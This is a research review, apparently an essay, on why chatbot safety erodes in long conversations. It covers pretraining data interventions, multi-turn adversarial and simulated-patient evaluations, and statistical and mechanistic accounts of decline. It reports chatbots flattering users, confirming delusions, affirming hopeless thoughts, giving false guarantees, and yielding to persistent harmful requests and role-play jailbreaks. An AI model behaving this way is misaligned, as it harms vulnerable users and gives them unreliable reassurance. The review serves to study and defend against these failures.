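| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect near-random choices as much as a tendency towards misconduct. The 9% for the model that had seen good examples is harder to explain that way. The effect also carried over to scenarios that the synthetic documents didn't cover. After identical safety training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, that model chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one.

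Good examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%. Each full run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, which limited the researchers to one run per condition, so they can't tell how much of the difference is chance. They also found that good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe data makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

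Adding good examples early in training mattered less than one might expect. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of training before the chat stage, the finished chat model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% when the examples ran through the whole of pretraining. The late version used a tenth as much synthetic text, which was less than a thousandth of all the model's training text, and lost only about two points on the ability tests. This result fits poorly with the theory that a dataset's size determines how strongly it influences the model, and it suggests that text used late in training has a good deal more influence than its volume would imply. It also helps developers, because they could apply the method to an existing base model.

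### Filtering, rewriting and labelling

The most common way to deal with dangerous pretraining text is to filter it out. Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), for the finding that rigorous filtering can keep a model from learning chosen technical topics. A gentler method is to rewrite the text. Li and colleagues report that Maini and colleagues (2025) and Sam and colleagues (2026) used an aligned model to make unsafe passages safer while keeping information that may help a model tell safe from unsafe behaviour.

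In Li and colleagues' experiment with invented drugs, rewriting the harmful passages worked no better than filtering them out, which had failed. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model answered 62.0% of harmful questions. A stricter filter that removed every mention of a harmful outcome brought the figure close to zero. But it also removed side effects that a patient might need to know about, and accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

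Their alternative keeps the text and adds labels. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier marks each one as safe or unsafe, with the type of danger. The text ends after an unsafe label, so the model learns to stop there. The chat training uses the same labels, and the finished model writes them as it replies. The labelled model, which had stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning, also answered 75.0% of safe questions correctly in the invented world.

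Li and colleagues also pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of labelled real text. They compared it with an ordinary safety-trained model and SafeLM, a model of the same size that Maini and colleagues trained using a combination of filtering, rewriting and safety tags. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the ordinary model and SafeLM each complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, while the model trained on labelled text complied with 7%. Li and colleagues report that their model kept its general ability, though labelling the corpus requires running a classifier over all 100 billion tokens.

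The 7% figure depends on the provider controlling the fine-tuning. For each model, Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of its original training examples into the fine-tuning data. They also prompted the labelled model to begin each reply with a label. Without these precautions, the labelled model complied with 79.5% of requests after harmful fine-tuning and 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning. Later training can evidently still weaken safety that starts in pretraining, and a company that downloads such a model and fine-tunes it in the usual way would lose much of the benefit.

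Li and colleagues also trained a version that learned the labels only in the chat stage, which helps to separate the effects of pretraining and labelling. It recognised 80.4% of unsafe replies, compared with 91.2% for the model that had also seen labels in pretraining, though it raised slightly fewer false alarms. Both held up well after harmless fine-tuning, but the chat-only version soon stopped writing labels after harmful fine-tuning. Labels in pretraining therefore help most against deliberate attack, and a well-meaning developer might get much of the protection from the chat stage alone.

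### Where there is no dangerous fact to remove

None of these experiments used long emotional conversations. Most tested single requests, harmful openings or a choice between two options. *ShallowDefend* came closest because it tested conversations of several turns, but the user in them was trying to extract something harmful.

Filtering looks least promising in the case of the woman who withdrew from her friends over a month. A developer can remove instructions for making a nerve agent because few texts contain them. But the sentences that harmed her, such as telling her that skipping one evening is all right, appear in many letters, novels and advice columns, where they are usually kind and often correct. A filter strict enough to remove them would be like the one that deleted every side effect, and would probably leave a chatbot unable to comfort anyone. It would also miss one likely source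 of the problem, raters' preference for agreeable replies, which influences the model only after pretraining.

Adding examples seems a better fit. Developers could write stories in which an AI companion notices that someone has stopped mentioning her friends and asks about them. Tice and colleagues included sycophancy among their topics, so their results are somewhat encouraging. But their scenarios state the dilemma and offer two answers. In a real conversation, the chatbot would first have to notice the dilemma without any sign of it in the latest message.

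The labelling methods have a similar weakness. In *ShallowDefend*, the model assesses what the user intends, and the woman intended nothing harmful. If her conversations had been in the training data, they would most likely have been among the harmless dialogues, where the rule rewards COMPLY. Li and colleagues' classifier would probably have marked each of the chatbot's replies as safe. Both methods could in principle use labels for the whole conversation, because the model has access to the earlier messages when it writes the label, but people would have to agree on what those labels should be and supply them.

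Recovery training could change in the same way. In Qi and colleagues' objective, $k$ is the number of harmful tokens within one reply. If $k$ were instead the number of agreeable replies within a conversation, the model would learn to change course after five or fifty of them by asking about the sister or the counsellor. The mathematics would be nearly the same. Choosing the examples would be the hard part, because a burglary guide is harmful from its first line, while people could reasonably disagree about which evening the chatbot should have stopped agreeing with her.

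## Simulated long conversations

Researchers usually study long conversations by having one language model play the user and another judge the chatbot's replies, because it would be unethical to keep a suicidal person talking to a chatbot for weeks to see whether its replies got worse. They can repeat such a conversation hundreds of times, but the results depend on how they instruct the simulated user and what the judge counts as a failure.

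### A user who keeps asking

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each model received two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice, such as doses, and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the model played the user, instructed to keep pursuing the original request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The safe-response rate is the share of replies labelled safe at a given point in the conversation.

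Salmani and Lewis measure depth by counting the messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the chatbot's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. They generated two versions of every message up to depth 11, which gave a tree of 2,048 complete conversations, and built ten trees for each model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so for longer conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths per model and request instead. The table gives the safe-response rates.

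| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. The rates fell by 39 to 57 points over the five replies after the first, and by only 16 to 23 more over the next 45. Each tree contains two first replies, so each starting rate in the short experiment is based on only 20 replies. With so few, a score of 100% is compatible with a true failure rate of a little over 10%. That uncertainty is much too small to explain the drop that followed.

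Llama Guard rated a growing share of the simulated user's messages safe, even as the share of the chatbot's replies it rated safe kept falling. For much of the conversation after depth 30 to 40, it rated around half or more of the user's messages safe. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation's history matters as well as the latest message. They also point out that an innocent-looking follow-up question can still pursue a harmful goal. The copy playing the user may also have been slipping out of its role. The decline in the chatbot's replies has several possible causes, including length, repetition and the chatbot's earlier concessions, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

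Two requests and one automated judge are a narrow basis for general conclusions. The medical results depend especially on the judge, because people can disagree about when helpful information becomes unsafe advice. The conversations also had little in common with those of the woman who withdrew from her friends over a month. She wasn't trying to wear down a refusal, and neither request asked for emotional support.

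### Patients who want reassurance

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, simulated people seeking mental health support. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 50 patient profiles, played the patients and judged the replies. Each conversation lasted up to 20 turns and ended as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary, for example by guaranteeing that the patient would be fine, taking on the role of a therapist or presenting itself as the patient's main support. In the scripted version, the patient followed a planned escalation whatever the chatbot wrote. In the adaptive version, the patient pressed on any weakness in the previous reply.

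| Model | Scripted conversations with a breach | Average turn of first breach, scripted | Average turn of first breach, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.7 | 4.0 |

With adaptive patients, all three models breached a boundary in 88% of conversations. Guarantees and promises of zero risk made up about half of the breaches in both versions, while direct medical advice was rare. A classifier designed to detect dangerous content would probably not flag "You will definitely be fine", but for someone with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, such assurances relieve anxiety briefly and can strengthen the need to keep asking.

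Each recorded breach was a single reply that a reviewer could have flagged, although the title suggests a gradual process. The script also affected when breaches occurred. In one profile, the patient was to spend the first six rounds talking about busy café shifts and trouble with a roommate, to build rapport before applying pressure. A chatbot that crossed a boundary at turn nine may not have faced a difficult message before then.

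*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) addresses cumulative harm more directly. It tested three open-source chatbots made for mental health support. In reply to 50 direct statements of crisis, the chatbots provided suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. A small Llama model then played patients with various conditions and attitudes, while a search algorithm steered the conversations towards paths that had already led to failures. The search found 67 distinct failure paths. All three chatbots missed crises that patients disclosed indirectly over several turns.

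The most common failure, with 19 paths, was the "validation spiral", in which a chatbot keeps affirming hopeless thoughts without offering another way to see them. In one example, the patient says in the fifth turn that everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot answers that feeling like a burden is painful and understandable. By the twelfth turn the patient sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot calls their exhaustion valid.

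Chandra and colleagues say that each of these replies appears appropriate by itself. That seems too generous to the fifth reply, because a clinician who saw only that exchange would probably expect the chatbot to ask about suicide. The replies to the withdrawn woman are a clearer case of cumulative harm, since nothing she wrote called for a crisis response.

We also can't infer from the 67 paths how often such failures happen, because the algorithm was designed to find them. Random exploration with the same computing budget found only 29. The judge, a model with 7 billion weights, was tested on 150 labelled segments. Averaged over the six types of failure, about 27% of its warnings were wrong and it missed about 32% of real failures. Three practitioners reviewed 12 of the transcripts, and in ten cases they agreed on whether there was a problem.

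### Measures that held steady or improved

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, by Judd, Vaz and colleagues, used people in place of both the simulated user and the automated judge. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt, one per message. After each message, they assessed the reply from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for a total of 829 replies.

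Only 14% of the replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem. When the latest message disclosed past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first turn to 0.8% at the seventh. But the odds that the model would acknowledge the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns. For a message disclosing past suicidal thoughts, that increase would raise the chance from 27% at the first turn to about 60% by the seventh. Nearly every reply expressed empathy throughout the conversations.

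The model's replies therefore became more alert and less welcoming. Judd and colleagues worry that a suicidal person could take this withdrawal as a rejection. The withdrawn woman had the opposite problem, because her chatbot was always ready to talk for another evening. Whether it is safe to invite someone to continue therefore depends on the case. Each new message also added a risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of a more serious one. The therapist who wrote each message was also the only one who assessed the reply.

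Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, scripted the user's side of 14 emotional conversations, with ten messages in each. They ran every script five times on each of three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated system scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six aspects of safety. Average empathy scores were almost the same for all three models, between 8.73 and 8.83, and stayed flat over the conversation.

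Crisis detection varied much more. In a conversation with a lonely retiree who was coming to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the first turn to 4.0 at the eighth, while the newer GPT-5-mini stayed at about 9.9. In another, where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o did worst at the second and third turns, averaging 3.6, and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o did better on the safety of its advice in a conversation about panic attacks, scoring 9.7 compared with 7.6 for GPT-5-mini.

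Scores were usually lowest in the middle of a conversation and recovered in the last few turns. This matches the script, in which the user hints at a crisis partway through and the problem eases towards the end. A chatbot can't miss a crisis before the user hints at one, so a drop from a score of 10 may mean only that the messages became harder to answer well. The scoring system belongs to a company that one of the authors founded, and the study has no human ratings to check it against.

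Matched conversations better separate the effect of length from that of content. In Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues' *Lost in Delusion* (2026), simulated users with 30 different backgrounds became more distressed over 16 turns. Each user had two versions of the conversation with the same course of distress, but only one included a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was a god. The table shows how often the chatbots at least partly confirmed a delusional belief.

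| Model | Turns with some confirmation, delusional version |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 | under 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B | 53–61% |

Every model stayed below 6% in the version without a delusion, so the conversation's length and distress weren't enough to produce the failure. Two commercial models largely avoided it even when the delusion was present. This is evidence that the failure can be avoided in emotional conversations, at least up to 16 turns. *SimAI* (2026) also found large differences between models in prolonged conversations with 42 simulated vulnerable users. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk score and GPT-4o the highest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between.

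### Thirty days with a companion

Few simulations cover close to a month. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 days of conversation, with up to seven turns a day, between chatbots and simulated users aged 3 to 29. Its 432 trials covered six models, 24 kinds of risk and three levels of psychological vulnerability. Each day, a separate part of the system updated the user's psychological state, and another scored the chatbot's safety from 0 to 4. The chatbot received three summaries of relevant earlier conversations each day instead of the whole history.

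The main result is the share of trials whose average score so far was at least as high as the score on the first day:

$$R_t = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of trials with } \bar{s}(t) \ge s(1)}{\text{number of trials}}$$

Here $s(1)$ is a trial's score on the first day and $\bar{s}(t)$ is its average score over the first $t$ days. By day 30 the share had fallen to 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5, 43.1% for GPT-5, 45.8% for DeepSeek-V3, 48.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51.4% for Qwen3-235B and 55.6% for GPT-4o. Most of the decline happened before day 20. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate long-term safety.

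This measure can fall even if the chatbot never changes. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might score 4 on 95% of days and 3 on the rest, at random. If a trial starts with a 4, its running average drops below the baseline at the first 3 and can never return. After 30 days, only about 26% of trials would still meet the condition. If scores instead varied evenly around a fixed average, about half the trials would meet it. The six models averaged 47%, so the results don't establish a decline. The levelling off is also hard to interpret, because a running average moves less with each new day.

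The average scores are more useful than the share of trials that scored as well later as on their first day. GPT-5 ranked second from last on that share even though it had the highest overall safety score. For simulated users aged 19 to 29, the models averaged 1.92 out of 4 on encouraging autonomy and 2.06 on helping users connect with other people, the two lowest scores across all 24 kinds of risk. The withdrawn woman needed both kinds of help from her chatbot. Such low scores are concerning whether or not they got worse over the month.

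### How risk accumulates without a decline

A chatbot doesn't have to get worse for long use to be riskier than short use. If each reply fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ replies is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.005$ and $n = 200$, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is $1-0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. Someone who received seven replies a day would reach 200 in about a month. A developer who tested single replies could correctly report that 99.5% were safe, even though most users who received 200 replies would get at least one that was unsafe.

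Failures are unlikely to be independent, and clustering changes the result considerably. If the chatbot failed on 5% of replies with one user in ten and never with anyone else, the average would still be 0.5%, but only about 10% of users would see a failure in 200 replies. Those users would see about ten each. A developer couldn't tell this from the first case using only the average over all replies, and would need to know which replies came from the same conversation.

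A rising failure rate can also produce the same total as a constant one. In the table, the constant rate is 0.5% per reply, and the rising rate grows steadily to 1% at the two-hundredth reply.

| Replies so far | Chance of at least one failure, constant rate | Chance of at least one failure, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 22% | 6% |
| 100 | 39% | 22% |
| 200 | 63% | 63% |

To distinguish them, researchers need to record when each conversation first fails. For each position, they can then take the conversations that have not failed earlier and calculate the share that fail there. If the failure rate is constant, this share is the same at every position.

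Cheng and colleagues recorded the turn of the first breach, so their results can be compared with what a constant risk per turn would produce. In the scripted version, 87.3% of conversations had a breach within 20 turns. A constant risk of about 9.8% per turn would produce the same total, with the first breach at turn 7.3 on average. The actual average was 9.2, so the risk rose as the conversation went on, as one would expect when the script applies more and more pressure. With adaptive patients, a constant risk would put the average at turn 7.2, but it was 4.6. The risk was therefore concentrated early, perhaps because some patients found a weakness quickly while breaches were much harder to produce in other conversations. Both versions used the same models, so the timing depended heavily on the patient's tactics.

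The safe-response rate in Salmani and Lewis's experiment is a different quantity, because their conversations continued after a failure. It can fall even if the chance of giving in is constant, since conversations that have already gone wrong may stay unsafe. For GPT-OSS and the medical request, the drop from 90% to 46% over five replies would fit a constant 12.6% chance of giving in at each reply, with no recovery. By the fifty-first reply, that would leave about 0.1% of conversations safe. The measured rate was 28%, so either the model sometimes returned to safe replies or it was much less likely to give in during some conversations than others. Records of each conversation's whole sequence of labels would help distinguish these explanations.

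Even if the failure rate clearly rises during a conversation, the cause could be that later messages are harder. A direct test would send the same message at the fifth reply, at the hundred-and-fiftieth and in a new conversation, repeating each condition many times. If the chatbot failed more often later on, the earlier conversation would have to be the cause. Researchers could then vary that history, using only small talk in one version and growing distress in another.

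These calculations would all miss cumulative harm like the withdrawn woman's. If the judge passes every reply, $p = 0$ and the calculated chance of a failure is zero however long the conversation lasts.

### Simulated users and automated judges

A simulated user follows instructions to persist, escalate or disclose more, whereas a real person might lose interest, phone a friend or come back in a better mood. Aquilina and colleagues checked their simulated users more carefully than most. Two raters with training in clinical psychology labelled a sample of the messages. Their labels agreed well with the intended level of distress (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but less well on whether a delusion was present (0.57). This shows that the messages roughly matched what the researchers intended, but not that a distressed person would have written them.

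Another problem is that Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to create the simulated patients, play them and judge when a chatbot had failed them, so any error in how the model represents patients could affect every stage. They checked by hand whether the breaches recorded in 20 patients' conversations met the criteria, but this wouldn't show whether the patients were realistic.

Automated judges seem more dependable on explicit safety than on emotional quality. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, agreement between the judge and human raters, on a similar scale, was 0.72 to 0.82 for the three safety measures but only 0.31 to 0.55 for the four empathy measures. The human raters also agreed with each other much less about empathy, so the judge doesn't account for the whole gap. Keeman and Keeman cite an experiment in which superficial features of a reply, especially apologetic language, changed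 automated judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. A chatbot that apologises often might therefore score better without being any safer.

How much of the conversation the judge sees also matters. Aquilina and colleagues' judge saw at most three earlier turns along with each reply, which is enough to recognise a reply that endorses a delusion but not a user's slow withdrawal over a month. Showing the judge the whole conversation could cause a different error, as Salmani and Lewis warn that an increasingly hostile conversation may influence how a classifier labels the latest reply.

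Simulations are weakest as evidence about what happens to the user. In Shen and colleagues' system, a user's attachment or anxiety is a number between 0 and 1 that another model can adjust by up to 0.2 each evening. A month-long rise in attachment therefore reflects that model's predictions about how people respond, and only records of real users could show whether those predictions are right.

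## Explanations for the decline over a long conversation

### Every reply has its own first tokens

Since every reply has its own opening, the experiments on opening tokens don't explain why a chatbot's hundredth reply should be worse than its first. Write $x_k$ for the user's $k$-th message and $y^{(k)}$ for the reply to it. The probability of that reply's first token is

$$\pi\big(y^{(k)}_1 \mid x_1, y^{(1)}, x_2, y^{(2)}, \dots, x_k\big)$$

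During a conversation only the text after the bar changes, so any decline must come from what the user or the chatbot has written.

Shallow alignment can still make a long conversation more harmful. In the earlier break-in example, with its partly invented numbers, the chat model opened harmfully in one reply out of 1,000 and then continued harmfully 57% of the time. If a long history raised the rate of harmful openings to one in 20, harmful replies would rise from about 0.06% to 2.9% of the total. With Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which cut the continuation rate to 4.5%, the same history would produce harmful replies only 0.2% of the time. Deeper alignment would therefore prevent most of the increase, but shallowness doesn't explain why harmful openings became more common.

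### Continuing its own concessions

A language model continues the text it is given, which includes its own earlier replies. Once a chatbot has told someone twice that he is on to something, a third such reply becomes more likely because it is consistent with the first two. Lyu and colleagues use the term "autoregressive consistency" for the same tendency within a single reply.

Ordinary tasks provide some evidence that models do worse over a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving the instructions either all at once or bit by bit over a conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average in the conversations, mainly because the models became less reliable. Models that made a mistake did not recover. In a study closer to emotional use, Luke Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and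 Gemini 3 Pro elaborated on delusional ideas as the conversation history grew, according to a summary in MINT Research's *Alignment Failures and Control* (2026). All three models have since been deprecated.

The largest body of evidence comes from real chat logs. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm, in logs that Stanford researchers had already labelled. They estimated how several factors changed the odds that the next reply would be undesirable. The odds ratio, which is 1 when a factor makes no difference, was 4.7 for the share of earlier content labelled undesirable and 2.7 for such a label on the user's latest message. The ratio for conversation length was 1.04, statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

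Johnson and Huo overstate their case when they argue that this ranking excludes rival accounts, including any in which length itself makes the model's behavior worse. An odds ratio depends on the unit of measurement, and a share, a yes-or-no label and a length have no natural unit in common. The estimate for length also holds the share of earlier undesirable content fixed. If long conversations go wrong because concessions accumulate, the share already accounts for that effect, and length would show no additional effect.

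An earlier failure can also predict a later one even when nothing carries over between replies. Imagine a chatbot that fails on 2% of its replies in half of all conversations and on 20% in the other half, with every reply independent of the last. A failure then doubles the odds of failure in the next reply, because the conversation is more likely to be one of the bad ones. Johnson and Huo partly deal with this problem by shuffling the labels within each conversation 100 times. Undesirable replies followed one another more often in the real order than in any of the shuffled ones (the correlation between neighbours was 0.09, against an average of −0.07 after shuffling). So something does persist from one reply to the next, but it could be the user staying on a subject for several messages.

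An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could keep the user's messages, rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies to be kind but firm, and have the chatbot generate the next reply. If the new reply were as bad as the original, the earlier concessions would not be the cause.

### A formula for tipping points

Johnson and Huo, physicists at George Washington University, also propose a mechanism. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (*Patterns*, October 2026), they derive a formula for the point at which a model's output tips from desirable to undesirable.

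They represent each kind of content as a vector. For the question "Is the Earth flat?", $A$ is the prompt, $B$ averages the model's internal representations of six desirable phrases such as "The Earth is round", and $D$ does the same for six undesirable ones. They then reduce the whole network to a single attention step. The model takes a weighted average of everything so far, with more weight on text that resembles the latest item, and outputs whichever of $B$ and $D$ has the larger dot product with that average. After the prompt and $n$ desirable items, $D$ wins if

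$$n\,e^{B\cdot B/T}\,(B\cdot D - B\cdot B) \;>\; e^{A\cdot B/T}\,(A\cdot B - A\cdot D)$$

where $T$ is a scaling constant. Solving for $n$ gives the tipping point. If the prompt lies closer to $D$ than to $B$, the right-hand side is negative and the output is undesirable from the start. Otherwise it begins well, and if $B\cdot D$ exceeds $B\cdot B$, each desirable item pulls the average a little closer to tipping.

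Earlier conversation adds terms to the right-hand side of the formula, which shift the tipping point in an intuitive way. With the vectors from one of Johnson and Huo's illustrations, $T = 1$, and a history that contains the prompt twice, the output tips after two desirable items. Adding two passages that lean towards $D$ makes it tip after one, while adding two that lean away from $D$ makes it tip after four.

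However, delayed tipping from good output to bad requires the vector for bad content, $D$, to be longer than the vector for good content, $B$. If they had the same length, $B\cdot D$ could never exceed $B\cdot B$. There is no obvious reason why harmful content should have a longer vector.

The tests are weaker evidence than the headline figures suggest. Six models, each with 124 to 410 million weights, continued three loaded prompts. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. If each prediction had a 13-in-18 chance of being correct, at least 16 would be correct about 9% of the time. The paper also defines the "observed" tipping point at the token level as the first step at which the text is at least as close to $D$ as to $B$. The prediction of immediate tipping uses the same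 comparison after the first token, so agreement on immediate cases is largely guaranteed by the definitions.

In a separate check, Claude and human readers classified the sentences by meaning. Their classifications agreed with the geometry in 16 of 18 cases on whether any undesirable output appeared. The two disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat". But the undesirable category included off-topic and degenerate sentences as well as harmful ones, and very small models ramble.

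In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the simplified model can't represent safety training and that Johnson and Huo tested only old, basic models. Johnson replies that these models share the design of frontier systems and that some were fairly large. Their *Fusion-fission* paper adds Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, and reports 19 correct predictions out of 21, which partly answers the complaint about size. But none of the seven models is a safety-trained assistant, so the results can't show how a chatbot's safety training fails. Johnson and Huo say that such training could move $B$ and $D$ far enough apart to prevent tipping for a given subject.

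They believe the chat-log analysis confirms a prediction they published in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). They acknowledge that the analysis used the Stanford labels and computed no vectors. It supports the general idea that undesirable content leads to more undesirable content, but that idea doesn't depend on their formula. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that the formula works best when one good and one bad answer dominate. It is hard to see which six phrases would define the bad answer for the woman who withdrew from her friends over a month, since "you can answer when you feel ready" would fit in the good set or the bad one.

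### Drifting out of character

The model may also gradually stop playing the assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this in three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its hidden states in each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model's internal state is.

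They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with other models playing the user. The target models stayed close to their default when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever of three models played the user. The coding conversations had the same limit on turns, so length alone can't have caused the difference.

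Lu and colleagues gave the models 2,750 different openings that cast them in various roles, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. Models tended to give harmful answers more often the further an opening had moved them from the assistant role, but the correlations were only moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant role therefore makes bad behaviour possible but doesn't determine what the model does instead.

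The intervention, activation capping, stops the model from moving too far. At several layers, it replaces the hidden state $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $v$ is the axis as a vector of length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position along it and $\tau$ is a floor. With a floor of 5, a state at position 7 stays as it is and a state at position 3 moves up to 5. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

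Most of that evidence comes from jailbreaks. For emotional conversations, Lu and colleagues offer only a few examples. In one, a simulated user withdraws from everyone, and Qwen replies, "I will be with you forever". When they replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen still comforted the user but suggested connecting with other people. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the withdrawn woman's case, but it is a single conversation, and the user said outright that they would never talk to anyone else again.

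It is less clear whether "drift" is the right word. The wording of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved between replies. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. If so, the model appears to drift because the user becomes more vulnerable. But if the latest message is about panic attacks, the earlier ones were probably therapy-like too, and they may account for part of its apparent effect. The test proposed earlier, sending the same message after different histories, would separate the two influences.

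In one of their examples, they cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice until several practical questions had brought its state back to the assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although its earlier concessions were still in the transcript. Such concessions evidently don't prevent a model from refusing later.

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, deliberately changed the character of three small models. They added directions for up to eight harmful support habits, such as validating feelings without offering guidance, to the models' hidden states. They then tested the models on 112 conversations, made by splitting real users' messages into 20 sentences and sending them one at a time. Unsteered models scored consistently well across all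 20 turns, while steered models' scores fell significantly after the second turn.

Chia and colleagues see a cumulative effect. The steering strength was constant and the unsteered models coped with the same sentences, so the steered models may well have been building on their own bad replies. They may also just have handled the more serious sentences worse. Because the researchers introduced the traits themselves, the experiment shows how a change in a model's character would affect a conversation, but it doesn't show that conversations cause such a change.

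The drift explanation would be doubtful if replies got worse while the model stayed at the assistant end of the axis. This could easily happen, because in Llama the traits most similar to the default assistant included "patient", "diplomatic" and "supportive", which also describe the chatbot that kept telling the woman she could skip dinner.

### Agreement as a trained habit

Preference training can make a chatbot agree too readily even when it works exactly as designed. Suppose raters choose between a reply that agrees with the user and one that gently disagrees, and pick the agreeable one with probability $p$. At the lowest point of the DPO loss, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

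$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that used to agree half the time would agree 98% of the time, even though the raters only mildly preferred agreement. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, and raters also care about accuracy. The calculation still shows how a slight bias in the ratings can become a strong tendency in the model.

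Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment, in which several models learned to exploit insecure users, is good causal evidence. The warmth training described earlier also raised sycophancy, but that training used imitation, not ratings.

But a trained habit of sycophancy should be present from the first message, so it can explain growing harm only if the user changes, as the withdrawn woman did. Researchers could test this by sending her last message in a new conversation, with a line or two of background. If sycophancy were the only cause, the chatbot should approve just as readily. If it objected there and approved only at the end of the month, the earlier conversation must have contributed to its approval.

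Lu and colleagues' capping results suggest that flattery sometimes comes from a model drifting away from its trained assistant character. In another of their conversations, a user came to believe he was developing a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen called him a "pioneer". Lu and colleagues describe this as sycophantic. Capping, which holds the model to its assistant character, largely removed the flattery. If the flattery had been part of that character, capping should have preserved it. Comparing one developer's model before and after preference training, on the same long conversations, would show how much of the flattery comes from that training.

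### Losing sight of early messages

A chatbot's operating instructions usually stand at the start of its context, the text it can draw on for a reply. So does much of what the user first said about herself. In an attention step, token $i$ receives the weight

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ scores its relevance. The weights always add up to 1, so every new token competes with the old ones. If all tokens scored equally, 200 tokens of safety instructions would get half the weight in a context of 400 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000. This isn't inevitable. The instructions would keep their half if each of their tokens had 99 times the weight of an ordinary one, and models can learn to score important text that highly.

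Lu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Li and colleagues that models departed from a character set in their instructions within a few turns, as their attention to those instructions weakened. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* reports that Anthropic researchers found models up to 30 times more likely to miss a subtly dangerous action near the end of a long interaction. That figure is the worst case, and overlooking something recent is a different problem from losing early instructions.

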